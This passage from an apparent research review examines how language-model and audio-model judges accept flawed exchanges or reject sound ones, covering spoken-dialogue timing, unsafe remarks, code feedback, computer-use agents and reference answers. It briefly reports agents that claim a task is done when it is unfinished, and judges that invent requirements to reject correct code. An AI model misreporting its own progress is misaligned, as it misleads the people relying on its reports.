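Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right on only 20 of the 273 synthetic exchanges, while random guessing would be right on about half. The model may have confused the two labels, or many of its answers may have contained no readable score.

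At least some of Qwen's answers must have been missing or unreadable, assuming that its accuracy of 0.073 and macro-F1 of 0.081 are both correct. Macro-F1 can't be higher than accuracy when every answer is a readable 0 or 1. Confusion between the two labels therefore can't be the only cause of the low accuracy. If it were, swapping every 0 and 1 would raise accuracy from 7% to 93%, and an untrained model would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by a wide margin.

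Unreadable answers probably explain much of the result, though Chen and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. But the same model scored 49% and 52% on the real recordings with the same prompt, and it's unclear why it would follow the output format for real conversations and not for synthetic ones.

Similar doubts apply to the other weak open models. Audio Flamingo 3 and Audio-Reasoner scored about 30% on the synthetic sets, and Qwen2-Audio scored 9% on one of them, while rejecting everything would have scored about 40%. A judge can only do worse than both always accepting and always rejecting if it gets the labels backwards or doesn't give usable answers. These models were therefore useless as zero-shot judges in this setup, but not necessarily lenient.

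### When the instructions and the labels disagree

The judges' instructions may have allowed some of the flaws they accepted. In Chen and colleagues' scripts, a late reply can come after as little as two seconds of silence, but the prompt's example of a long pause is more than three seconds. A judge that accepted a 2.5-second delay would be marked wrong even though it followed the prompt.

The prompt also doesn't define a brief overlap, so the judge has no threshold to apply when the assistant in the flight example talks over the user for 2.4 seconds, which most people would find rude. It doesn't mention backchannels either. When an assistant stops talking because the user said "Okay", there may be no long pause and almost no overlap, so a judge that checked only for those two things would miss the problem.

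People don't fully agree on these cases either. When Shamsaie and Modarressi asked annotators whether overlaps were acceptable, the annotators' agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That's good agreement, but it leaves room for dispute over borderline cases. A judge that reports no interruption when two people talk at once is still wrong, but the measured error rates include some disagreements about which overlaps are acceptable.

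### Unsafe remarks in spoken dialogues

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges notice when an assistant says something harmful in an otherwise ordinary conversation. They took 100 safe synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to make it unsafe. The rewrites covered eight categories of harm, such as hate, deception and self-harm, at five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser then read each new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each differing from a safe original in a single turn.

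The judges rated each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1. Because they gave scores and no verdicts, they have no false acceptance rate. Ivry and Watanabe instead measured how far the average score fell below the average for safe dialogues. If *s*₀ is the average for safe dialogues and *s*ᵢ is the average at severity *i*, then

sensitivity = the smallest value of *s*₀ − *s*ᵢ across the five levels.

With accurate transcripts, the text model Llama 3.1 8B had a sensitivity of 0.457. The audio models were less sensitive even with their best type of input, at 0.280 for Audio Flamingo 3, 0.231 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.23 for MERaLiON. Qwen2-Audio scored safe dialogues at about 0.8 on average, so a drop of 0.23 would leave an unsafe dialogue at about 0.57, which would pass if a developer accepted everything above 0.5.

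Audio input helped some models and hurt others. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.154 from audio alone and 0.28 from transcripts, while MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone.

| Judge | Transcript | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2-10B | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
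| Qwen2-Audio-7B | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

A negative number means that, for at least one level of severity, the judge rated the unsafe dialogues as safer than the originals. These results don't agree with the main evaluation. Given both audio and transcript, Qwen2-Audio has a sensitivity of 0.231 there and −0.114 here. Ivry and Watanabe don't explain the difference, so the exact values aren't very reliable.

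Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the five levels of severity correctly with every type of input, so it could evidently distinguish worse remarks from milder ones. But at the level where its score fell least, the drop was 0.08 or less. A judge like this could be useful for ranking dialogues and still accept nearly all the mildly unsafe ones at a fixed threshold.

Whether that would be a mistake depends on how mild they are. The lowest level is a "subtle hint of negativity or slight unease", which many people wouldn't call unsafe. To check the labels, the researchers had five people rate 60 safe dialogues and 100 unsafe ones. The raters flagged 90% of the dialogues at the lowest level, 96% at the next and all of the more severe ones. They also flagged 15.3% of the safe dialogues. Ivry and Watanabe suspect that asking people to look for safety problems made them see some that weren't there. The study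 doesn't give a false alarm rate for the models.

Details that shouldn't matter also affected the judges' sensitivity. Replacing the accurate transcripts with ones from Whisper, a speech recogniser, cut Llama's sensitivity from 0.457 to 0.282, even though the better version of Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Llama's sensitivity also differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. For Qwen2-Audio, this difference was 0.029 with transcripts alone, but adding audio raised it to 0.294. Changing the prompt could shift a judge's sensitivity by up to 0.4.

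Replacing a safe turn with a synthetic reading of the same words raised safety scores by 0.014 to 0.031. This would make the unsafe dialogues look slightly safer than they should, but the effect is too small to explain the larger differences between judges.

### No comparable tests of newer audio models

No published tests seem to measure how well audio models from late 2026 detect interruptions, late replies and similar flaws. In the closest recent test, by Tang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked specific instructions against timestamped transcripts, which is much easier than listening to a recording and deciding whether anything went wrong.

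Researchers have mostly tested newer audio judges in other ways. Park (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested six judges, including Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, on speech attributes such as emotion. When a written description with a wrong emotion label replaced the recording, the accuracy of five judges fell to 10% or less. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) uses full-duplex calls, but it compares a judge with people on audio fidelity.

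The benchmark *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) comes closer, since one of its six criteria is how natural the interaction sounds. Its automated judge compares generated speech with real recordings. The judge agreed with the most common human choice 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the criterion, and agreed most often on natural interaction. These rates count half an agreement when either the judge's choice or the most common human choice, but not both, was a tie. The results are encouraging, but agreement on comparisons doesn't show how many flawed conversations the judge would accept if it judged each one separately.

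Many benchmarks avoid the problem by measuring timing with fixed rules and using the judge only to assess the words. *HiPLEX* (2026) describes this approach in Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used test of voice systems. The judge receives what the user said before and during the interruption, along with the system's reply, and rates the reply's relevance from 0 to 5.

A voice system can therefore get a high rating even when its timing is terrible. In *D2* (2026), GPT-4o gave one version of a system an average of 4.56 out of 5 for its replies after interruptions. In a separate test, the same version wrongly started talking during about 79% of users' pauses. GPT-4o was not asked to judge these intrusions, so it didn't overlook them. But a developer who looked only at the quality score would think the system was nearly perfect.

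Fixed rules can also be too strict. *InteractionBench* (2026) fails any reply that starts more than 50 milliseconds before the user has finished. The typical human reply starts about 150 milliseconds early, so a person with normal timing would often fail.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves out silences, interruptions and overlapping speech because they're hard to capture in transcripts, and lists a comparison of audio and text judges on these behaviours as future work. Suitable recordings already exist. For *TurnNat*, Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 pairs of short clips from the Seamless Interaction recordings, which Chen and colleagues also used. Each pair contains an original clip and a version in which the researchers delayed a reply by 1.2 to 2 seconds, moved it forward to overlap with the other speaker, removed or inserted a turn, or added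 too many backchannels. They built the pairs to test models that predict when people will speak, but researchers could also give the altered clips to an audio language model one at a time and count how many it accepts.

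## Leniency and strictness across text conversations and other tasks

Acceptance bias also occurs outside speech, with judges missing many flaws in text conversations, programming feedback, and the work of AI agents that operate computers. But some models are too strict on the same tasks, and in some settings false rejections are the bigger problem.

### Group chats in random order

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on casual group chats between three AI characters about topics such as hobbies or planning a heist. Eight graduate students compared pairs of chats on the same topic and picked the better one or called a tie. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the open model Llama 3.3 70B did the same for 319 pairs.

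The judges agreed only slightly with the students. Cohen's kappa was 0.11 to 0.18 between judges and students, compared with 0.29 among students and 0.68 among judges. Part of the disagreement comes from ties, which the students called in about 21% of comparisons and the judges almost never did, although the prompt allowed them. But even when the students had a preference, the judges matched it only about 60% of the time. Chats by GPT-5.1 won 44% of the students' comparisons and 86% to 100% of the judges', depending on the judge.

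The researchers then shuffled the lines of GPT-5.1's chats on ten topics, so that a reply could come before the remark it answered. They paired each shuffled chat with an intact one by a smaller model, Qwen 3 30B. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both preferred the shuffled chat on all ten topics.

This is a striking failure, but it doesn't give a false acceptance rate, because the judges were choosing between two chats rather than deciding whether either was acceptable. Qwen's chats also won only 18% of their comparisons when people judged them. A judge could have noticed the disorder and still preferred GPT-5.1's writing. Comparing each scrambled chat with its own original would have tested more directly whether the judges noticed the disorder.

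### Missing empathy and common sense

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) had judges look for specific flaws in each conversation. They collected 600 conversations between simulated users and eight open chatbots, 100 in each of six languages. Annotators with a background in linguistics marked whether each conversation contained any of eight problems, such as incoherence or a lack of empathy. The six judges, which received the same guidelines, were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

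In one Chinese conversation, a chatbot congratulates a user on getting a driving licence and offers to recommend a bar. It then suggests cocktails and never mentions driving. A human annotator called this unsafe and lacking in common sense, and rated the conversation 2 out of 5, while GPT-4.1 rated it 5.

Every judge had an F1 score above 0.8 for recognizing conversations without a given problem, but even the best judges scored below 0.4 for detecting a lack of empathy, a lack of common sense or an irrelevant reply. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.2 for detecting a lack of empathy or common sense, and above 0.95 for conversations without those problems.

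The high scores don't show that the judges can detect flaws. If 5 of 100 conversations lack empathy, a judge that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0.97 for the other 95 and zero for the five. A low F1 for a flaw can come from false alarms as well as missed cases, but for most kinds of flaw the judges found a much smaller share than people did. Their reluctance to criticise varied by flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 150 of the 600 conversations as incoherent, so it didn't approve everything, though that count doesn't prove it was too strict.

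The human labels have limits too, since agreement about empathy, corrected for chance, ranged from only 0.39 to 0.54 in the four languages with two annotators. The researchers also chose many of the conversations because GPT-4.1 had found a problem in them. Flaws that GPT-4.1 can't detect are probably underrepresented, so judges may miss even more flaws in ordinary use.

The same team had found a similar pattern among weaker models a year earlier. *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) used 10,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. In one, a woman worries that no new job will pay as much as her current one, then says her current job doesn't pay well. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and small open models such as Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B. They recognised good replies and were usually right when they flagged a problem, but missed many failures of coherence, common sense and engagement.

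GPT-4 supplied the reference labels here. People checked a sample of 200 and, on average, considered 86% of its verdicts on problems correct. GPT-4 may have been too strict about engagement, since it often objected to short replies like "ok" and "sure". When Mendonça and colleagues left engagement out, the share of flawed replies for which GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations covered all the labelled problems rose from 36% to 68%.

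People may be lenient as well. In a separate check, annotators rated replies and then saw GPT-4's list of problems. Most of those who changed a score lowered it. Either they had overlooked real flaws or the list swayed them, and the experiment can't show which.

### Feedback on student code

The clearest measurement of acceptance bias comes from feedback on student code rather than dialogue. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 language models write comments to help the students fix them. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked nearly 6,000 comments by six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code that wasn't there.

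Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (TPR) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones (TNR). They also tended to miss the same invalid comments: 26% were missed by all 14 judges, and only 2% were obvious enough for every judge to catch.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%). The table applies these rates to 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid.

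| | Judge with TPR 96%, TNR 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comments rejected | 37 of 925 | 150 of 925 |
| Invalid comments accepted | 56 of 75 | 35 of 75 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 82% |

Accepting every comment would be 92.5% accurate, better than either judge. Gemini has the lowest accuracy, although it catches about twice as many bad comments as the first judge.

Gemini must have recognised flaws that the first judge couldn't, rather than simply rejecting more comments. If the first judge had changed acceptances to rejections at random until its TPR fell to Gemini's 83.8%, its TNR would have risen only to about 35%. Gemini still leaned toward acceptance, since it accepted nearly half of the invalid comments and rejected only a sixth of the valid ones. But valid comments were so common that only about one in five of its rejections was correct.

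The test wasn't strictly zero-shot because the prompt contained a worked example in which the right verdict was "valid", which may have nudged the judges toward acceptance. The judges also failed to return a usable label for 9.7% of the comments. Jain and colleagues reduced the resulting errors by combining judges and statistically correcting their scores, but they didn't test other subjects.

Judging a comment on code is partly like judging a conversation, because many different comments can be right and a bad one often sounds plausible until the judge compares it with the student's program. A reply that ignores a user's correction can sound just as plausible. But code feedback has no interruptions or awkward silences, so we can learn little about spoken conversations from the exact rates.

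### Unfinished computer tasks

AI agents can operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell if such an agent has finished its task. They recorded 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, some of them 100 steps long. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent succeeded in 43% of the runs.

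The 27 judges saw the last five screenshots and a written record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The table shows some of the results. The hard set has 284 runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed about, and 70% of the 284 are failures.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | TPR, hard set | TNR, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
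| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |

On the full set, 23 of the 27 judges had a higher TPR than TNR, though the gap was small for the best ones. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and, narrowly, GPT-5. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost everything, while GPT-5.2 rejected more than two thirds of the successful runs.

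The most common mistake, accounting for two thirds of all errors, was accepting an unfinished task. In many of these runs, the agent said at the end that it was done. The scripted voice assistant failed in much the same way when it said it understood a correction to a travel plan but kept the cities in the wrong order.

Sun and colleagues write that accepting failures was the leading error for every judge and made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. Their figures contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose rates on the full set imply about 119 rejected successes and only 45 accepted failures.

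Strict judges typically erred by rejecting runs that reached the goal by an unexpected route, treating detours as failures, or rejecting results that the final screen didn't confirm.

Unclear instructions are a less likely explanation for these errors than for those in Chen and colleagues' tests of spoken conversations. The annotators used some demanding rules, such as failing an agent that gave a correct answer from memory instead of looking it up. But the judges' prompt included that rule and also warned that the agent's record might falsely report success.

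Judges were even more lenient when grading how well an agent did a task. They had to say whether a successful agent had also changed something it shouldn't have, such as a user's settings, and most judges gave nearly every run the top rating. The best judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 58.7% across the rating levels, compared with the 50% it would have scored by giving every run the same rating.

### Answers checked against a reference

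Model judges can be lenient even when they are given the correct answer. In an early study, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave models 400 trivia questions and asked other models to mark the answers using a list of correct ones. The task is unusually clear, and individual human markers agreed with the majority of markers 98.5% of the time.

The researchers estimated leniency with a simple model. A judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c. In the remaining cases it guesses, and it guesses "correct" with probability *P*₊. The two rates follow from this:

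TPR = *P*c + (1 − *P*c) × *P*₊

TNR = *P*c + (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*₊).

A judge with no preference would have a *P*₊ of 0.5. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas to the published estimates.

| Judge | *P*c | *P*₊ | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 98.7% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96.0% | 91% |
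| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 94% |

Most judges leaned toward "correct" when unsure, and weaker judges usually did so more. Llama 2 70B even accepted many answers that were only "Yes" or "Sure". JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, leaned strongly toward "incorrect".

Vague answers were much harder to judge correctly than wrong ones. For example, a model asked to name the five Tudor monarchs might write "Edward" and "Mary" without saying which Edward or Mary. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that the human markers considered too vague.

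A judge tested on legal questions was instead too strict with vague answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used the judge to compare GPT-4o's answers about statutes with official ones, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, for a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 97%. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were accurate but short on detail, and people had accepted them.

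Human markers demanded more detail than the model judges did on the trivia task and less on the legal task. Whether a judge counts as lenient or strict therefore depends partly on the standard set by the people it is compared with.

Judges of maths and reasoning problems can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones in the same test. *SLMJury* (2026) examined three small open models, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, and found that 60% to 65% of their errors came from accepting a wrong answer. The false rejections were mostly in competition maths and general reasoning, and some of the rejected maths solutions used unusual notation or an unfamiliar derivation.

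### Rejecting correct code

Judges can also be too demanding when they review whole programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models gave for rejecting code that met its requirements. The models sometimes invented requirements, focused on unlikely edge cases, rejected programs as too slow when speed was not a requirement, or reported boundary errors in correct loops.

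An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), found similar reasons when researchers read through the mistakes of eight models. In 19% of the false rejections, the model had misunderstood what the code did. In others, it faulted the code for using functions it hadn't been shown, even though they were part of Java's standard library. In a few cases, the model was right to reject the code, which contained a bug that the tests had missed.

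These judges worked with programs, as Jain and colleagues' judges did, but on a different task. A judge of code looks for bugs and can report one that isn't there, while a judge of feedback reads someone else's claim about a bug and may accept it. This could explain why models are too harsh when judging code and too lenient when judging feedback, although no study here has tested the same judges on both.

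### What determines the direction of error

On the same task, some models can be lenient judges and others strict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), judges checked chatbot answers for violations of human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, all missed more violations than they wrongly reported. Fanar missed about 14 for every false report with one zero-shot prompt and about 20 with another. ChatGPT wrongly reported more violations than it missed. Adding examples to the prompt made both Fanar and ChatGPT more balanced, so examples don't make every judge stricter.

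The next table shows whether judges tended to be lenient or strict on each of five tasks. The second row comes from Chiang and colleagues' study of spoken role-play, and the last from Tang and colleagues' test of voice assistants.

| Task | Leaned toward accepting | Leaned toward rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Completing computer tasks | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, most open models | GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
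| Realism of spoken role-play | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Respect for human rights | Grok, Gemini, Fanar | ChatGPT |
| Trivia answers | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo | JudgeLM-7B |
| Following instructions about timing | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was lenient in one test and strict in another. It accepted about 20% of the failed computer tasks and rejected only 2.5% of the successful ones. In Tang and colleagues' timing test, it accepted only 6% of the failures but rejected 20% of the successes. The timing test's explicit rules and fixed procedure for checking them may have made it stricter, but the two tests differ in many other ways, including what counts as a failure.

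More capable models tend to be less lenient, but not consistently. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were nearly balanced on computer tasks, and the smaller Qwen models were among the most lenient. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was stricter than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Jain and colleagues' study, some models that ranked highly with users had a poor true negative rate (TNR).

Reliability also depends on the criterion. The judges in *MEDAL* found factual errors much more reliably than a lack of empathy. A developer can't tell from overall accuracy that a judge reliably detects one kind of flaw but misses almost all cases of another.

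The share of flawed items has a different effect. It doesn't necessarily change a judge's TPR or TNR, but it can change which error is more common. If *f* is the share of items that are flawed, false acceptances outnumber false rejections when

*f* × (1 − TNR) > (1 − *f*) × (1 − TPR).

A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% makes more false acceptances than false rejections when more than about 5% of the items are flawed. In 1,000 items with 2% flawed, it would make 15 false acceptances and 39 false rejections. Someone who compared only these counts would call the judge strict, even though it accepts three quarters of the flawed items.

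This helps explain why, in Thakur and colleagues' study, the judges that agreed best with people tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances, even though they guessed "correct" when unsure. In the guessing model, that happens whenever the share of correct answers is higher than *P*₊, which is 69% for GPT-4 Turbo. The same caution applies to *SLMJury*'s figure of 60% to 65%, because it is a share of errors and would change with a different mix of right and wrong answers.

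False rejections can be a serious problem when a product rarely fails. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 automated judges on its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how false alarms became the main problem there, because even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are real failures. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a judge that catches it and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for each real failure. MagicSchool made its judges less sensitive and kept a collection of severe failures to check that the judges could still catch them.

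Most models tested between 2024 and mid-2026 can therefore fairly be called lenient judges on open-ended tasks, where a flawed response can look fine until the judge checks it against something else. The evidence is strongest for code feedback and computer use, where studies had large samples and human labels. It is weaker for text conversations, where studies either compared chats in pairs, which gives no false acceptance rate, or relied on labels that people often dispute. Some judges were too strict, including GPT-5.2 on computer tasks and the judge of legal answers. Neither the task nor the model's name was enough to predict which way a judge would err.

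## Why judges accept flawed exchanges

Researchers have proposed five explanations for acceptance bias, and several can apply to the same judge. The judge may miss the flaw, or detect it but excuse it. It may have no standard to check the response against. It may treat fluent style as a sign of quality, or its training may have made it agreeable.

Thakur and colleagues' guessing model helps separate these explanations. In it, a judge identifies the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise guesses, accepting with probability *P*₊. A judge that lacks information has a low *P*c, so it makes more errors of both kinds. Acceptance bias also requires a high *P*₊, because a judge that guesses could just as easily reject.

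Some of the evidence on why judges accept flawed exchanges comes from experiments that changed one factor and kept the others fixed, which can show a cause. The remaining evidence compares different judges or different questions, which shows only correlation.

### Not perceiving the flaw

A plain transcript looks the same whether an assistant answers a question about hiking gear after half a second or after four. A judge that reads only the transcript must therefore accept late replies as often as prompt ones. If it accepts 95% of the prompt replies, it will also accept 95% of the late ones, for a true negative rate (TNR) of 5%. A more capable judge would do no better, because processing can't recover a distinction that the input doesn't contain. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) cite this general result, called the data-processing inequality, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*.

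Developers still use transcripts to evaluate full-duplex systems. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to answer closed questions about each conversation from an anonymised transcript. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same conversations, its scores differed by only 0.04 on average. This agreement is reassuring for questions such as whether a speaker kept to an assigned role, but the two judges would also agree if both missed a delay that the transcript didn't show.

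Audio contains the timing, but a model may represent it poorly. Chen and colleagues argue that models trained mostly on text or on single-track audio have no explicit representation of silence or overlap. GPT-4o's apparent failure to notice a barge-in fits this explanation, but it is a single case. Experiments that changed the input are more informative. Phi-4-Multimodal was much better at telling which of two agents sounded more human when it had audio instead of a transcript, so some of its errors with transcripts came from the missing sound. Leaving out training on who spoke when cut the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' own model on human–machine recordings from 77% to 39%, though GPT-4o may lack something different.

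Poor perception explains a low *P*c. It could also raise *P*₊ if the judge treats "I found no flaw" as "there is no flaw", a natural mistake when the prompt allows only two answers.

### Perceiving the flaw but excusing it

A judge that gives one overall score has to weigh several qualities, so a reply's relevance and politeness may outweigh its bad timing. The judge may also count the event under the wrong criterion, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done when it called the barge-in natural.

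In *Style Over Substance*, an early experiment on written answers, Wu and Aji had models and crowd workers evaluate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When the models rated each quality separately, their evaluations improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy. The models could evidently detect some of the errors they had let pass in an overall rating. Separate ratings made no significant difference for the crowd workers.

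This shows that asking for a single score causes some misses, but it doesn't prove that the judges had detected the errors and accepted the responses anyway. A question about factual accuracy also prompts the judge to check for factual errors, so the judge may have detected them only when given that question. The results from Vaugrante and Hagendorff's most detailed prompt are similarly ambiguous, because that prompt added examples as well as a stricter rule.

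A better test would have the judge list every overlap and silence, with times, before it gives a verdict. If the judge lists the interruption and still accepts the exchange, it noticed the interruption but excused it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a procedure much like this in the sketching example. It excused the overlap but overlooked the late apology, so a judge can make both kinds of error on the same transcript.

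### Having no standard to check against

The evidence is strongest for this explanation, because several experiments gave the same judge the same responses with and without a correct answer.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 difficult questions with model answers. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered the questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then marked the same responses. The table shows their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when they marked one response at a time.

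| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Same, expert reference | Questions it couldn't answer, no reference | Same, its own answer as reference | Same, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
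| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on questions it couldn't answer itself. This is only an association, since those questions may be harder to mark for other reasons. On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, adding an expert reference raised its agreement from 0.16 to 0.81, and this effect is causal because nothing else changed.

The reference answer has to be correct. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question, so extra text alone did little. Agreement rose to 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. When experts edited the reference to make it wrong, agreement fell to 0.21 because judges rejected correct responses. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges were more likely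 to accept wrong responses that they had written themselves, especially when they had no reference or used one they had written.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge errs toward accepting or rejecting responses. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference answer. In the most affected settings, adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally matched human annotators' verdicts.

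*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports both error rates from a newer experiment. The experiment used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type of cell, with correct answers computed from 45,441 device records. Three judges marked 4,530 answers, of which about 20% were correct. The last two columns apply the guessing model to these results.

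| Judge | Answer key | TPR | TNR | *P*c | *P*₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 88.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 89.7% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 54.3% | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 83.0% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 42.0% | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Removing the answer key cut *P*c sharply for all three judges but didn't make them all lenient. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 leaned toward rejection, wrongly rejecting 31% of the correct answers and accepting 11% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B leaned toward acceptance to about the same degree with or without the key. A missing standard therefore explains why a judge makes many errors, but whether it leans toward accepting or rejecting depends partly on the model.

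The direction of the bias also depends on which answers the judge reads. One of the six systems that produced the answers could query the database of devices directly. Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that only searched text. The published accuracy figures imply that it also accepted about 84% of the database system's correct answers, which gives a *P*₊ of 0.75. The judge was therefore lenient with this system, although it was strict with most answers. Many of the system's mistakes, such as computing a mean when the question asked for a median, produce answers that look just like correct ones. Showing the judge the query and its results reduced false acceptances to 26.0%, and showing it the key reduced them to 0.8%.

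Giving a judge extra material helps only if the material can settle the question. When Han and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to eight passages from relevant papers, its agreement with the correct verdicts barely changed, with kappa rising from 0.56 to 0.58. Eight passages are too few to confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers.

Showing a judge the relevant source material, when it is available, can matter more than the choice of judge. In one conversation that Kumar and colleagues studied, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had three retrieved passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot. On a set of such factual checks, three judges had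 a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The judges scored similarly to one another in each case, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

News summaries, like conversations, have many acceptable versions. Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge the article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, presumably because the judge faulted summaries for differing from the reference. The reference summary alone was no more useful to the judge than having no source at all.

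For many flaws in conversation, the transcript already contains the standard the judge needs. If the user asks for Barcelona first and the assistant puts Madrid first, the judge can catch the error without outside knowledge, so a missing standard can't explain why it misses the error. A missing standard is a more plausible explanation when the judge has to decide whether a reply was kind enough, or an overlap short enough, and the prompt gives no rule.

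### Mistaking style for substance

A judge that can't check the content of a response may rely on features that usually accompany good responses, such as length, confidence or a polished tone. *Style over Substance*, a workshop paper on group conversations by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, concludes that its judges acted as style classifiers. The judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, agreed only slightly with people (a kappa of about 0.11 to 0.17). In tests on conversations altered in controlled ways, the judges could detect extreme changes of topic but preferred replies that sounded like an AI assistant over natural dialogue.

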